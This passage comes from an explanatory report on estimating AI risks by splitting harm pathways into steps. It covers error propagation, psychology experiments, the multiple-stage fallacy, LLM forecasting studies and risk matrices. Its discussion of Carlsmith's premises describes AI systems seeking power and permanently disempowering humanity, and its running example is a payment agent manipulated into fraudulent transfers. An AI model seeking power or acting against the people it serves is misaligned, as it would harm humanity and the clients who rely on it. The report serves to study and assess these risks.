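The assessor could split the steps further. The third payment-agent step, for example, might become three: the bank fails to notice that the payee's name is wrong, its duplicate check misses the payment, and its fraud software lets the transfer through.

Murray and colleagues see several advantages in smaller steps. An expert has fewer things to consider at once. AI benchmarks usually test narrow abilities, so they are easier to match to narrow steps. Smaller steps also make it clearer which safeguard matters most and where more research would help.

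But breaking up an estimate can remove knowledge from it. An expert who has seen many frauds may know roughly how often they succeed without being able to list every way they do. An estimate built from separate parts leaves out any route the assessor didn't include.

Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for different steps. Suppose one expert estimates how likely the agent is to issue bad transfers and has forged invoices in mind, which are common and look normal. Another estimates how likely the checks are to miss a bad transfer, but is thinking of the yen invoice, whose absurd amount is easy to catch. Multiplying their answers combines the frequency of one event with the detectability of another, so the result does not measure the risk from either forged or misread invoices, even if each expert is right about the case they imagined. This mismatch cannot arise if everyone estimates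 the outcome as a whole.

Murray and colleagues therefore use rules of thumb. They generally keep splitting until an expert could estimate each step and the model includes all the ways AI could affect the attack. They stop when splitting a step further would introduce more error than estimating it whole, which typically happens when there are data on the outcome but not on how it came about. If a bank knows what share of fraudulent transfers gets past all its checks, but not which check missed which transfer, the third step should stay whole. They also avoid steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path. "The thief chooses email or telephone" is a bad step because most of what follows depends on the choice. Modelling email and telephone as separate pathways is clearer.

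Participants in the 2026 expert workshop on AI risk modelling doubted that the available data justified more complexity. Jackson and colleagues report that when evidence is sparse or biased, extra detail may create a false sense of accuracy and make the result very sensitive to weak assumptions. Participants saw more promise in combining many weak signals to get at least the order of magnitude right, but they still disagreed considerably about how much detail a model should have. Any two estimates may also depend on each other, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of estimates, from 10 pairs with five estimates to 45 with ten.

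The workshop's doubts are strongest where a split replaces one guess with three. Dividing the third step helps much less if all three numbers would come from the same expert's general impression than if the company can test the duplicate check separately, which would let the assessor replace part of a guess with a measurement. Splitting a step therefore makes sense when separate evidence exists for its parts, or when the company must choose between safeguards that act on different parts.

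### Tests for a good step

Each step should be worded so that someone can tell afterwards whether it happened. "The client's settings let the agent send $1 million without approval" works because anyone with access to the settings can check. "The client trusts the agent too much" is too vague, because two reasonable people could look at the same client and disagree.

The wording of each question should also include the steps that came before. An expert who hears "How often do the checks miss a bad transfer?" may think of ordinary fraud, where a stranger tries to get into an account. The relevant question is how often the checks miss a bad transfer from an agent that the client has already authorised to move large sums. They may miss these transfers much more often, since they come from the usual place with the usual credentials.

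To test whether a step is necessary, the assessor can suppose that it doesn't happen and ask whether the pathway could still reach the top event. For example, knowing the finance manager's name helps a thief write a convincing email, but the thief could succeed without knowing it. Murray and colleagues leave out such "nice to haves". Including this one as a step would wrongly lower the estimate by multiplying it by the chance that the thief knows the name.

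Finally, each obstacle should reduce the estimate only once. Suppose the expert on the second step counts only the manipulated transfers that could get past the bank's checks. If the assessor then multiplies by the chance that the checks miss a transfer, the checks have lowered the estimate twice. Writing down where each step ends prevents most of this double counting. In this case, the second step ends when the agent sends the instruction, and the third ends when the bank releases the money.

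## When splitting improves an estimate and when it distorts it

Even with well-defined steps, a product of several estimates can be less accurate than a single direct guess, because the errors in the estimates multiply too. Splitting helps if the errors in the parts are small enough compared with the error in a direct guess and aren't all overestimates or all underestimates.

### How errors multiply

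Suppose an assessor wants to know how much thieves took from a city's shops last year using stolen cards. The assessor estimates the number of shops, the attempts per shop, the share of attempts that succeed and the loss per success, and multiplies them. Each estimate is typically about double or half the true value. If all four are double, the answer is 16 times the true value. More often, some are too high and others too low, and the errors partly cancel.

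Logarithms show how much cancelling to expect, because they turn multiplication into addition. If each estimate is the true value times an error $e_i$, then

$$\log_2(\text{estimate}) = \log_2(\text{true value}) + \log_2 e_1 + \log_2 e_2 + \log_2 e_3 + \log_2 e_4$$

On this scale, an estimate that is twice too high has an error of +1, and one that is twice too low has an error of −1. The typical error of each part (its standard deviation) is therefore 1. When errors are independent, their variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, add up. The four parts together have a variance of 4 and so a standard deviation of 2, which corresponds to a factor of $2^2 = 4$. In general, if $n$ parts are each off by a factor $f$, the product is typically off by

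$$f^{\sqrt{n}}$$

So the four-part estimate is more accurate than a direct guess that is typically off by a factor of 10, but less accurate than one that is off by a factor of 3. By the same formula, the four parts must each be off by less than a factor of about 3.2 to improve on the first guess, and less than about 1.7 to improve on the second.

This assumes that the errors are independent. If every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of an $n$-part estimate on the log scale is $\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}$ times that of one part. The four-part estimate is typically off by a factor of 9 with a correlation of 0.5, and by slightly more than 10 with a correlation of 0.6, so it no longer beats the poor direct guess. Correlations this high seem quite likely if one pessimistic person supplies all four numbers, or if all four rest on the same report.

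When the parts of an estimate all err in the same direction, adding them is safer than multiplying them. If every part is 20 per cent too high, their sum is also 20 per cent too high, but a product of four parts is 107 per cent too high. MacGregor's review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, warns that multiplying is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

### Experiments with quantities

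Psychologists have mostly tested splitting on questions whose answers can be found in an almanac. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), randomly divided 151 people into two groups. One group directly answered questions such as how many packs of Polaroid film Americans used in 1970, and the other answered a version split into parts. People given the split version gave more accurate answers, especially when they knew little about the subject. MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found an improvement in 1988, using 16 problems of the same kind.

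MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that splitting had helped on only some of the problems in earlier studies. They separated the hard problems, which had very large answers and wide disagreement, from the easier ones, which had smaller answers and rough agreement. They measured accuracy by the error ratio, which is the estimate divided by the correct answer, or the reverse, whichever is larger, so a perfect answer scores 1. Splitting cut the typical error ratio from 99 to 3 on six hard problems from the 1988 study, and from 18 to 5.7 on three from the 1975 study. On five easier problems from the 1988 study, it raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3.

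The drop from 99 to 3 probably exaggerates how much splitting helps. MacGregor and Armstrong chose the hard problems partly by how widely people's estimates varied, and estimates that vary widely can't all be close to the truth. Direct guesses were therefore likely to do badly on those problems.

Their own experiment is better evidence. They recruited 280 people through a University of Oregon newspaper and randomly assigned them to direct or split versions of ten problems, which produced 1,078 estimates. The table gives the typical error ratios.

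| Quantity (for the US, unless stated) | Correct answer | Direct | Split |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
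| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six problems with very large answers and worsened them for three of the other four. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large ones as roughly 20-fold, but they got this figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios is more natural, and it gives results ranging from a 50-fold improvement for car accidents to a slight loss for *TV Guide*, with the two middle problems improving by factors of 1.7 and 6.6. The gains for shoes and trousers were small enough to be due to chance.

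A split can go badly wrong when it replaces a moderately hard question with several that are just as hard, as happened with the question about Argentine immigrants. The answer had four digits, but people had to start from the population of the United States, a nine-digit number that they typically got wrong by a factor of 2. MacGregor and Armstrong found that the parts were no easier to estimate than the answer itself, and that the errors were not independent. An assessor could have removed one of the errors by looking up the population, but the same general mistake is easy to repeat with other questions.

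A wrong fact about one part can also distort the estimate. In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) trained people to design their own splits instead of using ready-made ones. People learned to do this well, but false information about one part could seriously bias the result.

Even where splitting helps, it seems to remove very large errors without producing many more close answers. Across the ten problems, 10.9 per cent of direct estimates came within a tenth of the truth, compared with 9.0 per cent of split estimates. People who estimated directly expected 38.9 per cent of their answers to be that close, and people who split the problems expected 32.6 per cent, so splitting reduced overconfidence only slightly.

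MacGregor and Armstrong suggest a trial before choosing a method. The assessor asks a small group to estimate both the whole quantity and its parts, and keeps the direct estimate if people agree more closely on the whole than on the parts. The trial is easy to run, but people can agree closely and still be wrong, for example if they have all read the same mistaken article.

### Experiments with probabilities

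Fewer experiments deal with probabilities, and the best-known ones test averages, not chains of steps. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, worked out mathematically how random error in the parts affects the combined probability. An invented example gives the idea. A manager wants the chance that builders finish a bridge late, which depends on the winter:

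$$P(\text{late}) = P(\text{harsh}) \times P(\text{late} \mid \text{harsh}) + P(\text{mild}) \times P(\text{late} \mid \text{mild})$$

Suppose a harsh winter has a 50 per cent chance, and the chance of finishing late is 60 per cent after a harsh winter and 20 per cent after a mild one. The overall chance of finishing late is then 40 per cent. If the manager's three estimates each have a random error of about 10 percentage points, the combined estimate has an error of about 8 points, because the errors in the two conditional estimates partly cancel. That is slightly better than a direct guess with an error of 10 points. But if the chances of finishing late are 90 and 10 per cent, the result depends so heavily on the estimated chance of a harsh winter that the combined error rises to about 11 points, which is worse than the direct guess.

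Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher then tested this kind of split in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996). They gave graduate business students 32 general-knowledge questions and repeated the questionnaire to measure consistency. Probabilities combined from conditional parts were more consistent and more accurate than direct ones. They attributed this to less random error and fewer overly extreme answers.

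The second of these benefits is less useful to an assessor of rare events. Moving answers away from 0 and 100 per cent helps overconfident students, but the right answer to "will this system cause a $100 million loss?" may be close to zero. The 1996 result is also weak evidence about multiplying a chain of four steps, because a product can be far smaller than any of its parts, while an average always lies between them.

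The experiments on quantities use the same arithmetic as splitting a risk, but their answers are not probabilities. There is some reason to expect splitting to help with small probabilities too. MacGregor and Armstrong tested only large numbers, but they thought that people would overestimate very small numbers just as they underestimate very large ones. Their example was an American's yearly chance of dying from botulism, which is one in 100 million. A split can replace such a number with several that people find easier to think about.

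There are also reasons to expect splitting to help less with AI harms than with almanac questions. Many parts of an almanac question have known values, while most steps towards an AI harm do not. Probabilities also can't exceed 100 per cent, so a step with a true probability of 80 per cent can be overestimated by at most a factor of 1.25, but underestimated by a factor of 2 or 10. Errors in likely steps therefore tend to make the product too low. And since a rare event either happens once or doesn't, nobody can score the final estimate as they could score a guess about wheat. The parts still need to be easier to estimate than the whole, but splitting probably won't produce 50-fold improvements here.

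### Missing branches and longer lists

The diagram itself can also influence the numbers. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked them to divide imaginary breakdowns among its branches. The branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine trouble, vandalism and "all other problems". Other people saw a tree with three of the main branches missing. They should have put the breakdowns from those branches under "all other problems", but mostly didn't. Students who saw the full tree put about 8 per cent there, and those who saw a shortened one put about 14 per cent, although the correct adjustment would have given about 47 per cent. Experienced mechanics did better, but made only about half of the adjustment needed.

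The experiment shows that people treat the list in front of them as nearly complete, even when it leaves out something as obvious as the ignition. Nobody compared the answers with repair records, so we don't know which group was closer to the truth.

Later studies looked at why. According to Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, the main reason is that missing causes don't come to mind, and confusion about which branch a cause belongs to makes the problem worse. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject showed less bias but still adjusted too little. Expertise therefore helps, but a new kind of AI system may have no experts comparable to experienced mechanics.

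Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more weight when the tree showed it as two separate branches. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support $s$, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of $A$ rather than $B$ is

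$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

A description that lists the ways an event could happen usually has more support than one that only names the event. The list reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten and makes the familiar ones more vivid.

In one of their studies, people estimated the percentage of deaths in the United States that have natural causes, and the average answer was 58 per cent. Others gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73 per cent. For unnatural causes, the single estimate averaged 32 per cent, while the separate figures for accidents, homicide and the rest added up to 53 per cent. Together, the separate figures come to 126 per cent of all deaths, which is impossible.

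In an AI risk assessment, a longer list of pathways will therefore probably raise the total estimate. Some of the increase corrects for real dangers the assessor had overlooked, but some may come only from the length of the list. An expert who is reluctant to go below 2 per cent for anything would give 20 independent pathways a combined probability of 33 per cent, however unlikely each one is. It helps to estimate the total before seeing the list, and then to ask which items are new.

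### The multiple-stage fallacy

Listing alternatives tends to raise an estimate, and listing required steps tends to lower it. Ten required steps, each 80 per cent likely, give a combined probability of only 11 per cent. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people can make almost anything look improbable by listing steps like this, and advised against the method altogether.

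His main example was an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for US president. Silver gave each a 50 per cent chance, which comes to about 2 per cent for all six. By the following March, Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, put it at 74 per cent, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

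The wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that one surprising result can't show that 2 per cent was too low, since events with a 2 per cent chance do sometimes happen. It traces the error to the 50 per cent chances given to the last two stages. These should have been much higher, because a candidate who has won four stages is clearly stronger than people had thought.

This is a failure to condition each step on the earlier ones. For example, suppose half the students in a school are strong and have a 99 per cent chance of passing any exam, while the other half are weak and have a 61 per cent chance. The pass rate in each exam is then 80 per cent. Multiplying ten of these rates together gives an 11 per cent chance that a random student passes all ten exams. The true figure is about 46 per cent, because about 90 per cent of the strong students pass all ten. A student who has passed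 nine exams is almost certainly strong and has a more than 98 per cent chance of passing the tenth.

The same thing can happen with the payment agent. If manipulated transfers have already left a client's account, the client probably has weak controls in general, so the automatic checks are also more likely to fail. Yudkowsky points out that people find this adjustment hard even when they know about it. Imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing one.

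He also points out that the listed steps may not all be necessary, because there may be other ways to reach the outcome, and that people avoid extreme probabilities. A step that deserves 99 per cent may get 85, and multiplying ten such steps would give 20 per cent instead of 90. People who have read about the dangers of overconfidence may be especially prone to this, and a sceptic who wants a low answer can always add more steps.

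The AND rule still holds. An outcome that requires ten uncertain things is often unlikely, and multiplying their probabilities guards against overrating a detailed story. Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected to the word "fallacy" because critics can use it to dismiss any estimate with several stages without showing what is wrong with it. One person quoted in the discussion recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used such estimates all the time. It seems better to treat Yudkowsky's objection as three things to check than as a reason to stop splitting.

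Splitting the opposite outcome too is a useful check. Suppose a team lists five things that must happen for an AI system to cause a disaster and gives each a 70 per cent chance, which puts the chance of disaster at 17 per cent. A second team lists four things that must go right to avoid the disaster and gives each an 80 per cent chance, which puts the chance of avoiding it at 41 per cent. The two answers should add up to 100 per cent but total only 58. At least one team has left out alternatives or estimated its steps badly, and each team's answer depends heavily on how it framed the question.

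The second answer isn't necessarily better. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the reverse of Yudkowsky's problem: an arguer who wants an event to seem likely can list many ways it could happen and slightly overestimate the probability of each. If the two answers disagree, the assessor has to re-examine the individual steps.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known use of this method for AI is Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which appeared in 2021. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to estimate the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He split this into six premises and estimated each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

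1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand their situation well enough to seek power: 65 per cent.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them: 80 per cent.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40 per cent.
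4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause great damage, such as more than a trillion dollars' worth: 65 per cent.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40 per cent.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of what the future could have been worth: 95 per cent.

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

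The result is about 5 per cent. It covers only this kind of catastrophe and excludes, for example, a war in which people use AI deliberately.

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. A product of six probabilities can double without a dramatic change in any of them. Raising the probabilities of the third and fifth premises from 40 to 57 per cent each would roughly double his original estimate.

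Open Philanthropy also published reviews of the report, and the reviewers' estimates ranged from far below a thousandth of one per cent to more than 77 per cent. The highest came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who gave one premise about 85 per cent, two about 95 per cent and the others nearly 100. Using six premises therefore doesn't force the answer to be low. The split showed where the reviewers disagreed, although it did not bring them any closer together. Soares's answer was about 15 times Carlsmith's, and more than half of that difference, on a logarithmic scale, came from the third and fifth premises.

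Soares also objected to the structure of Carlsmith's estimate. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he argued that it is the good outcome that needs many things to go right. The world has to be in a state where people can use advanced AI well, researchers have to solve the technical problem of making it safe, and the organisations that build it have to act sensibly. If any of these fails, the result could be disaster. On this view, Carlsmith should have listed the conditions for avoiding disaster and multiplied their probabilities.

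This applies the test of splitting the opposite outcome, and it is a fair challenge. However, the new list needs the same scrutiny as the old one. For instance, solving the technical problem isn't necessary if nobody manages to build such systems, or if the ones that go wrong are too weak to take over. Which version people prefer will depend on whether they think AI will be safe unless several things go wrong, as in Carlsmith's, or dangerous unless several things go right, as in Soares's. Much of the disagreement about the risk is already present in that choice, and multiplying the probabilities won't settle it.

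In 2023, a group of superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, estimated the same premises and reached a figure well below Carlsmith's. Progress in AI since then has made the probability given to the first premise look too low. Raising it to 100 per cent would, on its own, increase the product from 5 to 8 per cent, but the other estimates also need revisiting because they were made for a world in which such systems might arrive as late as 2070. Systems that arrive decades earlier leave less time to make them safe, which probably makes the third premise more likely, though experience with real systems could raise or lower its probability. Updating an old decomposition therefore means re-estimating every step, including those that aren't in the news.

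Carlsmith's estimate may also never get a fair test, because it concerns one event over about fifty years. SaferAI's models of yearly cyberattack losses cover a much shorter period, so at least some of their numbers could be shown to be wrong.

### Tests on language models

Language models can make hundreds of forecasts in an afternoon, so forecasting methods are much cheaper to test on them than on people. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues gave models 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024, such as whether Ukraine would regain Crimea that year. They varied the instructions and measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent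 scores 0.25. The models scored around 0.21.

Telling the models to decompose the event made no significant difference. Neither did asking for a Fermi estimate, which builds up a number from rough guesses about its parts. A longer prompt from expert human forecasters made the forecasts worse. The model had to give odds for the event, write two or three related statements, give new odds assuming each statement was true, and then give an overall answer. This worsened the Brier score by 0.023 compared with simply asking for a probability. The effect was significant in the main analysis, but not in a simpler one that also corrected for the number of prompts tested.

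This is weak evidence against decomposition. The instructions didn't explain how to combine the conditional odds, so the models had no set method for reaching a final number, and their answers averaged 50 per cent. The related statements also didn't have to be steps towards the event. The models date from 2024 and could not search the web, so they had no way to find better evidence for the parts than for the whole.

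Web research may determine whether splitting helps. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write three to five sub-questions for each of 500 questions about late 2025. GPT-5 researched and answered the sub-questions, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results in its final forecasts. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Bosse and colleagues call the improvement significant, but when they repeatedly resampled the questions, it appeared in only 94.4 per cent of the samples, slightly short of the usual standard.

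The improvement also has more than one possible cause. The version with sub-questions was based on more research, which the agents did two days later, when more news was available. A fair comparison would have given the direct forecast the same extra research on the same day. The gain came entirely from better calibration: events forecast at 30 per cent, for example, happened closer to 30 per cent of the time. The model became slightly worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

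A different problem arises if a model chooses the sub-questions badly. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether models can identify in advance which sub-questions matter. They define a crux as a question on which a model's separate forecasts of the same event differ, and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. For 59 college basketball games, they had a model list the likely cruxes beforehand, then forecast each game nine times. They compared the forecasts in pairs to find the actual disagreements. They then pooled both lists, grouped questions with the same meaning, and counted the groups that contained questions from both.

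Only 13.4 per cent did, compared with 39.2 per cent when the researchers shuffled the labels showing which list each question came from. The model's predictions therefore matched the real cruxes less often than they would have by chance. In one game, the model expected free throws to be decisive, but its forecasts differed over how many times one team had made its opponents lose the ball in an earlier game. The result was similar for 15 questions about world events (39.9 per cent against 70.9 per cent with shuffled labels), although the model had to name those cruxes without the web searches that its forecasts later used. Reading the reasoning behind a single forecast gave a list closer to the real one, but it still left out many of the cruxes.

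Reber and colleagues measured disagreement rather than accuracy, so a crux in their sense might have little effect on whether the forecast is right. They also mostly used small models. *CruxBench*, a related test from the same year, measures whether the questions a model names move prediction markets once the answers become known. Reber and colleagues report that the best model scored 0.016 bits of information, against 0.007 for picking moments at random.

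An assessor who asks a model to split a pathway should therefore not assume that its first list of steps contains the ones that matter. The assessor could instead reverse the usual order by first collecting several separate estimates of the whole scenario, each with its reasons, and then splitting the pathway where the reasons differ. Either people or models could do this. None of these studies tested whether it makes the final estimate more accurate, but it would at least direct the extra work to the points on which the answer seems to depend.

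## Choosing between probabilities, bands and measures of ignorance

Once a pathway has well-defined steps, the assessor has to decide what kind of estimate to give for each. An assessor who answers "5 per cent" claims to know more than one who answers "between 1 and 10 per cent", and the choice affects every later calculation.

Suppose a museum installs a new type of alarm and asks an engineer how likely it is to fail during a burglary. The engineer could give a single probability, such as 5 per cent. This means the engineer considers a failure as likely as drawing a red ball at random from a bag of 5 red balls and 95 white ones. The museum can use the number directly, for example when buying insurance, but cannot tell from it whether the engineer has tested the alarm a thousand times or never.

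The engineer could instead give a distribution over the probability. Perhaps the alarm fails 1 per cent of the time if the factory sealed its casing properly and 9 per cent of the time if it didn't, and the engineer thinks these equally likely. The average is still 5 per cent, so the answer for one burglary is the same. But the chance that the alarm fails in both of two burglaries is 0.41 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent for a known rate of 5 per cent, because a first failure would suggest a badly sealed casing. The drawback is that the engineer has to give a weight to every possible rate.

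An engineer who gives a likelihood band, such as "between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10", commits to a range but not to any particular value within it.

The last form separates evidence from ignorance. The engineer might put 2 per cent of the total weight on the alarm failing and 38 per cent on it working, and leave the other 60 per cent unassigned because nobody has tried the alarm in cold weather. The engineer then doesn't have to guess how the alarm would perform in the cold, but the museum has no single probability to use when buying insurance.

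### The scales in PRA for AI

PRA for AI uses bands for both likelihood and severity. Assessors give each scenario one of nine likelihood levels (LL) and one of six harm severity levels (HSL). A lookup table turns each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. The severity columns below show each level's minimum number of deaths, but Wisakanto and colleagues also define the levels by money, lost jobs, environmental damage and other measures.

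| Chance within the period | HSL-1: 1 death | HSL-2: 20 | HSL-3: 700 | HSL-4: 40,000 | HSL-5: 3.5 million | HSL-6: 500 million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LL-8: 1 in 10 to certain | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| LL-7: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| LL-6: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| LL-5: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| LL-4: 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
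| LL-3: 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| LL-2: 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| LL-1: 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| LL-0: less than 1 in a trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The designers set the death thresholds by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. They start from 21, multiply by 34 to get 714, then by 55, 89 and 144 in turn, and round the results. Each severity band is therefore wider than the one below it, which they justify by arguing that damage can cascade through society. Their examples include a bad multi-car crash for HSL-1, Hurricane Katrina for HSL-3 and the Second World War for HSL-5.

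Financial losses reach HSL-1 at $10 million and HSL-2 at $200 million, so losing $100 million through the payment agent would fall in HSL-1, "marginal but non-trivial". Most of the financial thresholds equal $10 million per death. That pattern would put the HSL-4 threshold at $400 billion, so the printed $40 billion is probably a mistake. The HSL-5 threshold of 15,000 job losses also looks wrong, because it is far below the 12 million for HSL-4.

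The likelihood levels have everyday examples too, such as rolling a six (LL-8) or being struck by lightning in a given year (LL-2). Some of these are in the wrong band. The designers put seven heads in a row in LL-7, but the chance is 1 in 128, which belongs in LL-6. They put three double sixes in a row in LL-6, but the chance is 1 in 46,656, which is too low for that band. They also swapped the straight flush and four of a kind. These errors matter because the examples are meant to guide people who have no data. An assessor who thinks a scenario is "about as likely as three double sixes" would enter a likelihood more than 40 times too high.

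The scale also has no level for chances between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. The chance of winning the American Powerball jackpot, 1 in 292 million, falls in this gap.

Wisakanto and colleagues chose bands because an exact probability for an unprecedented event suggests precision that nobody has. Bands also spare assessors from calculating an uncertainty for every estimate. However, the upper end of nearly every likelihood band is about ten times its lower end, so an estimate for a step that the company has tested thoroughly looks as uncertain as a guess. An assessor who can't say whether a chance is 1 in 5 or 1 in 5,000 would need four bands to express that.

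Multiplication makes this worse. Suppose an assessor puts all four of the payment agent's steps in the top band, between 1 in 10 and certain. If every step is close to certain, so is the pathway. If every step has a chance of 1 in 10, the product is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0001$$

or 1 in 10,000. The answer could therefore lie anywhere in the top four bands, and the risk level for a $100 million loss could be 4, 3 or 2. Each of the four ratings may be perfectly reasonable, but together they say very little about the pathway.

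### Objections to risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table that turns likelihood and severity ratings into a risk score. The risk analyst Anthony Cox has criticised such tables since the 2000s, and Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells one of his examples. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both leaks are "frequent". The first has negligible severity, so its risk is rated medium, while the second is more severe, so its risk is rated high. But the first leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, more than five times as much as the second.

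Matrices can do worse than chance when the more likely hazards cause smaller losses. For example, a matrix might rate a probability as high above 50 per cent and a loss as high above $50 million. A hazard with a 40 per cent chance of costing $35 million is low on both scales, so it is rated low, although its expected loss is $14 million. Hazards with a 60 per cent chance of costing $15 million or a 15 per cent chance of costing $60 million are each high on one scale, so they are rated medium, but their expected loss is only $9 million each. A company that used these ratings to allocate its safety budget would do worse than one that chose at random. Cox also calculated that a typical matrix can clearly and correctly rank fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

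A related mistake is to multiply the ratings. If "high" is 3 and "moderate" is 2, the score is 6, but Krisper points out that this 6 has no meaning because the ratings give only an order. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), on security risks in computing, found that scenarios with the same score could differ in actual risk by a factor of almost a thousand.

PRA for AI uses a lookup table instead of multiplying ratings, but reversals can still occur. A 1 in 500 chance of 50 deaths is rated LL-6 and HSL-2, which gives risk level 4. A 1 in 12,000 chance of 36,000 deaths is rated LL-4 and HSL-3, which gives risk level 3. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 in the first case and 3 in the second, so the scenario with the lower risk level is 30 times worse on this measure. The table also hides large differences in probability. An HSL-1 harm gets level 4 whether its chance is 2 per cent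 or 90 per cent.

Band edges also give managers an incentive to favor lower ratings. According to Krisper, lowering one borderline rating under the car industry's safety standard can halve the work needed to develop a component.

Defenders reply that almost anyone can use a matrix. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), which applies one to electric air taxis, says that matrices are easy to understand and encourage discussion, and warns that ranking hazards by exact numbers can also mislead. These are reasonable grounds for using a matrix in a meeting but much weaker grounds for using one to set priorities, because even a good discussion does not remove the reversals.

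Krisper concludes that assessors should give up matrices and use numerical ranges and distributions throughout. That goes further than the examples require. The likelihood bands in PRA for AI have numerical edges, so an assessor can still calculate with them. Most of the problem comes from replacing the likelihood and size of the harm with a single score. Keeping both and using the score only for a first sorting is safer.

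### Putting bounds on a probability

Interval methods extend the idea of a band. The assessor sets a lower and an upper limit for each input, as narrow or wide as the evidence supports, and calculates the lowest and highest results those limits allow. The limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 for the payment agent are an example.

The same approach, called probability bounds analysis, can deal with unknown connections between events. If events A and B have probabilities $a$ and $b$, and nobody knows how they are related, then

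$$\max(0,\ a+b-1) \;\le\; P(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \min(a, b)$$

If two safeguards each miss one attempt in ten, the chance that both miss the same attempt is between 0 and 10 per cent. For a quantity such as a shop's yearly losses from theft, the assessor can draw two curves instead of one and claim only that the true distribution lies between them. Analysts call this a probability box.

Bounds require few assumptions but are often very wide. An assessor can narrow them by assuming more, for example that each of the four steps is equally likely to lie anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale, and that the four positions are independent. There is then a 90 per cent probability that the chance of the pathway lies between about 1 in 900 and 1 in 11. This range is far more useful than "between 1 in 10,000 and 1", but the improvement comes entirely from the two assumptions, not from new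 information about the agent.

### Belief and Plausibility

Evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, is another way to leave a question partly open. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends it for AI.

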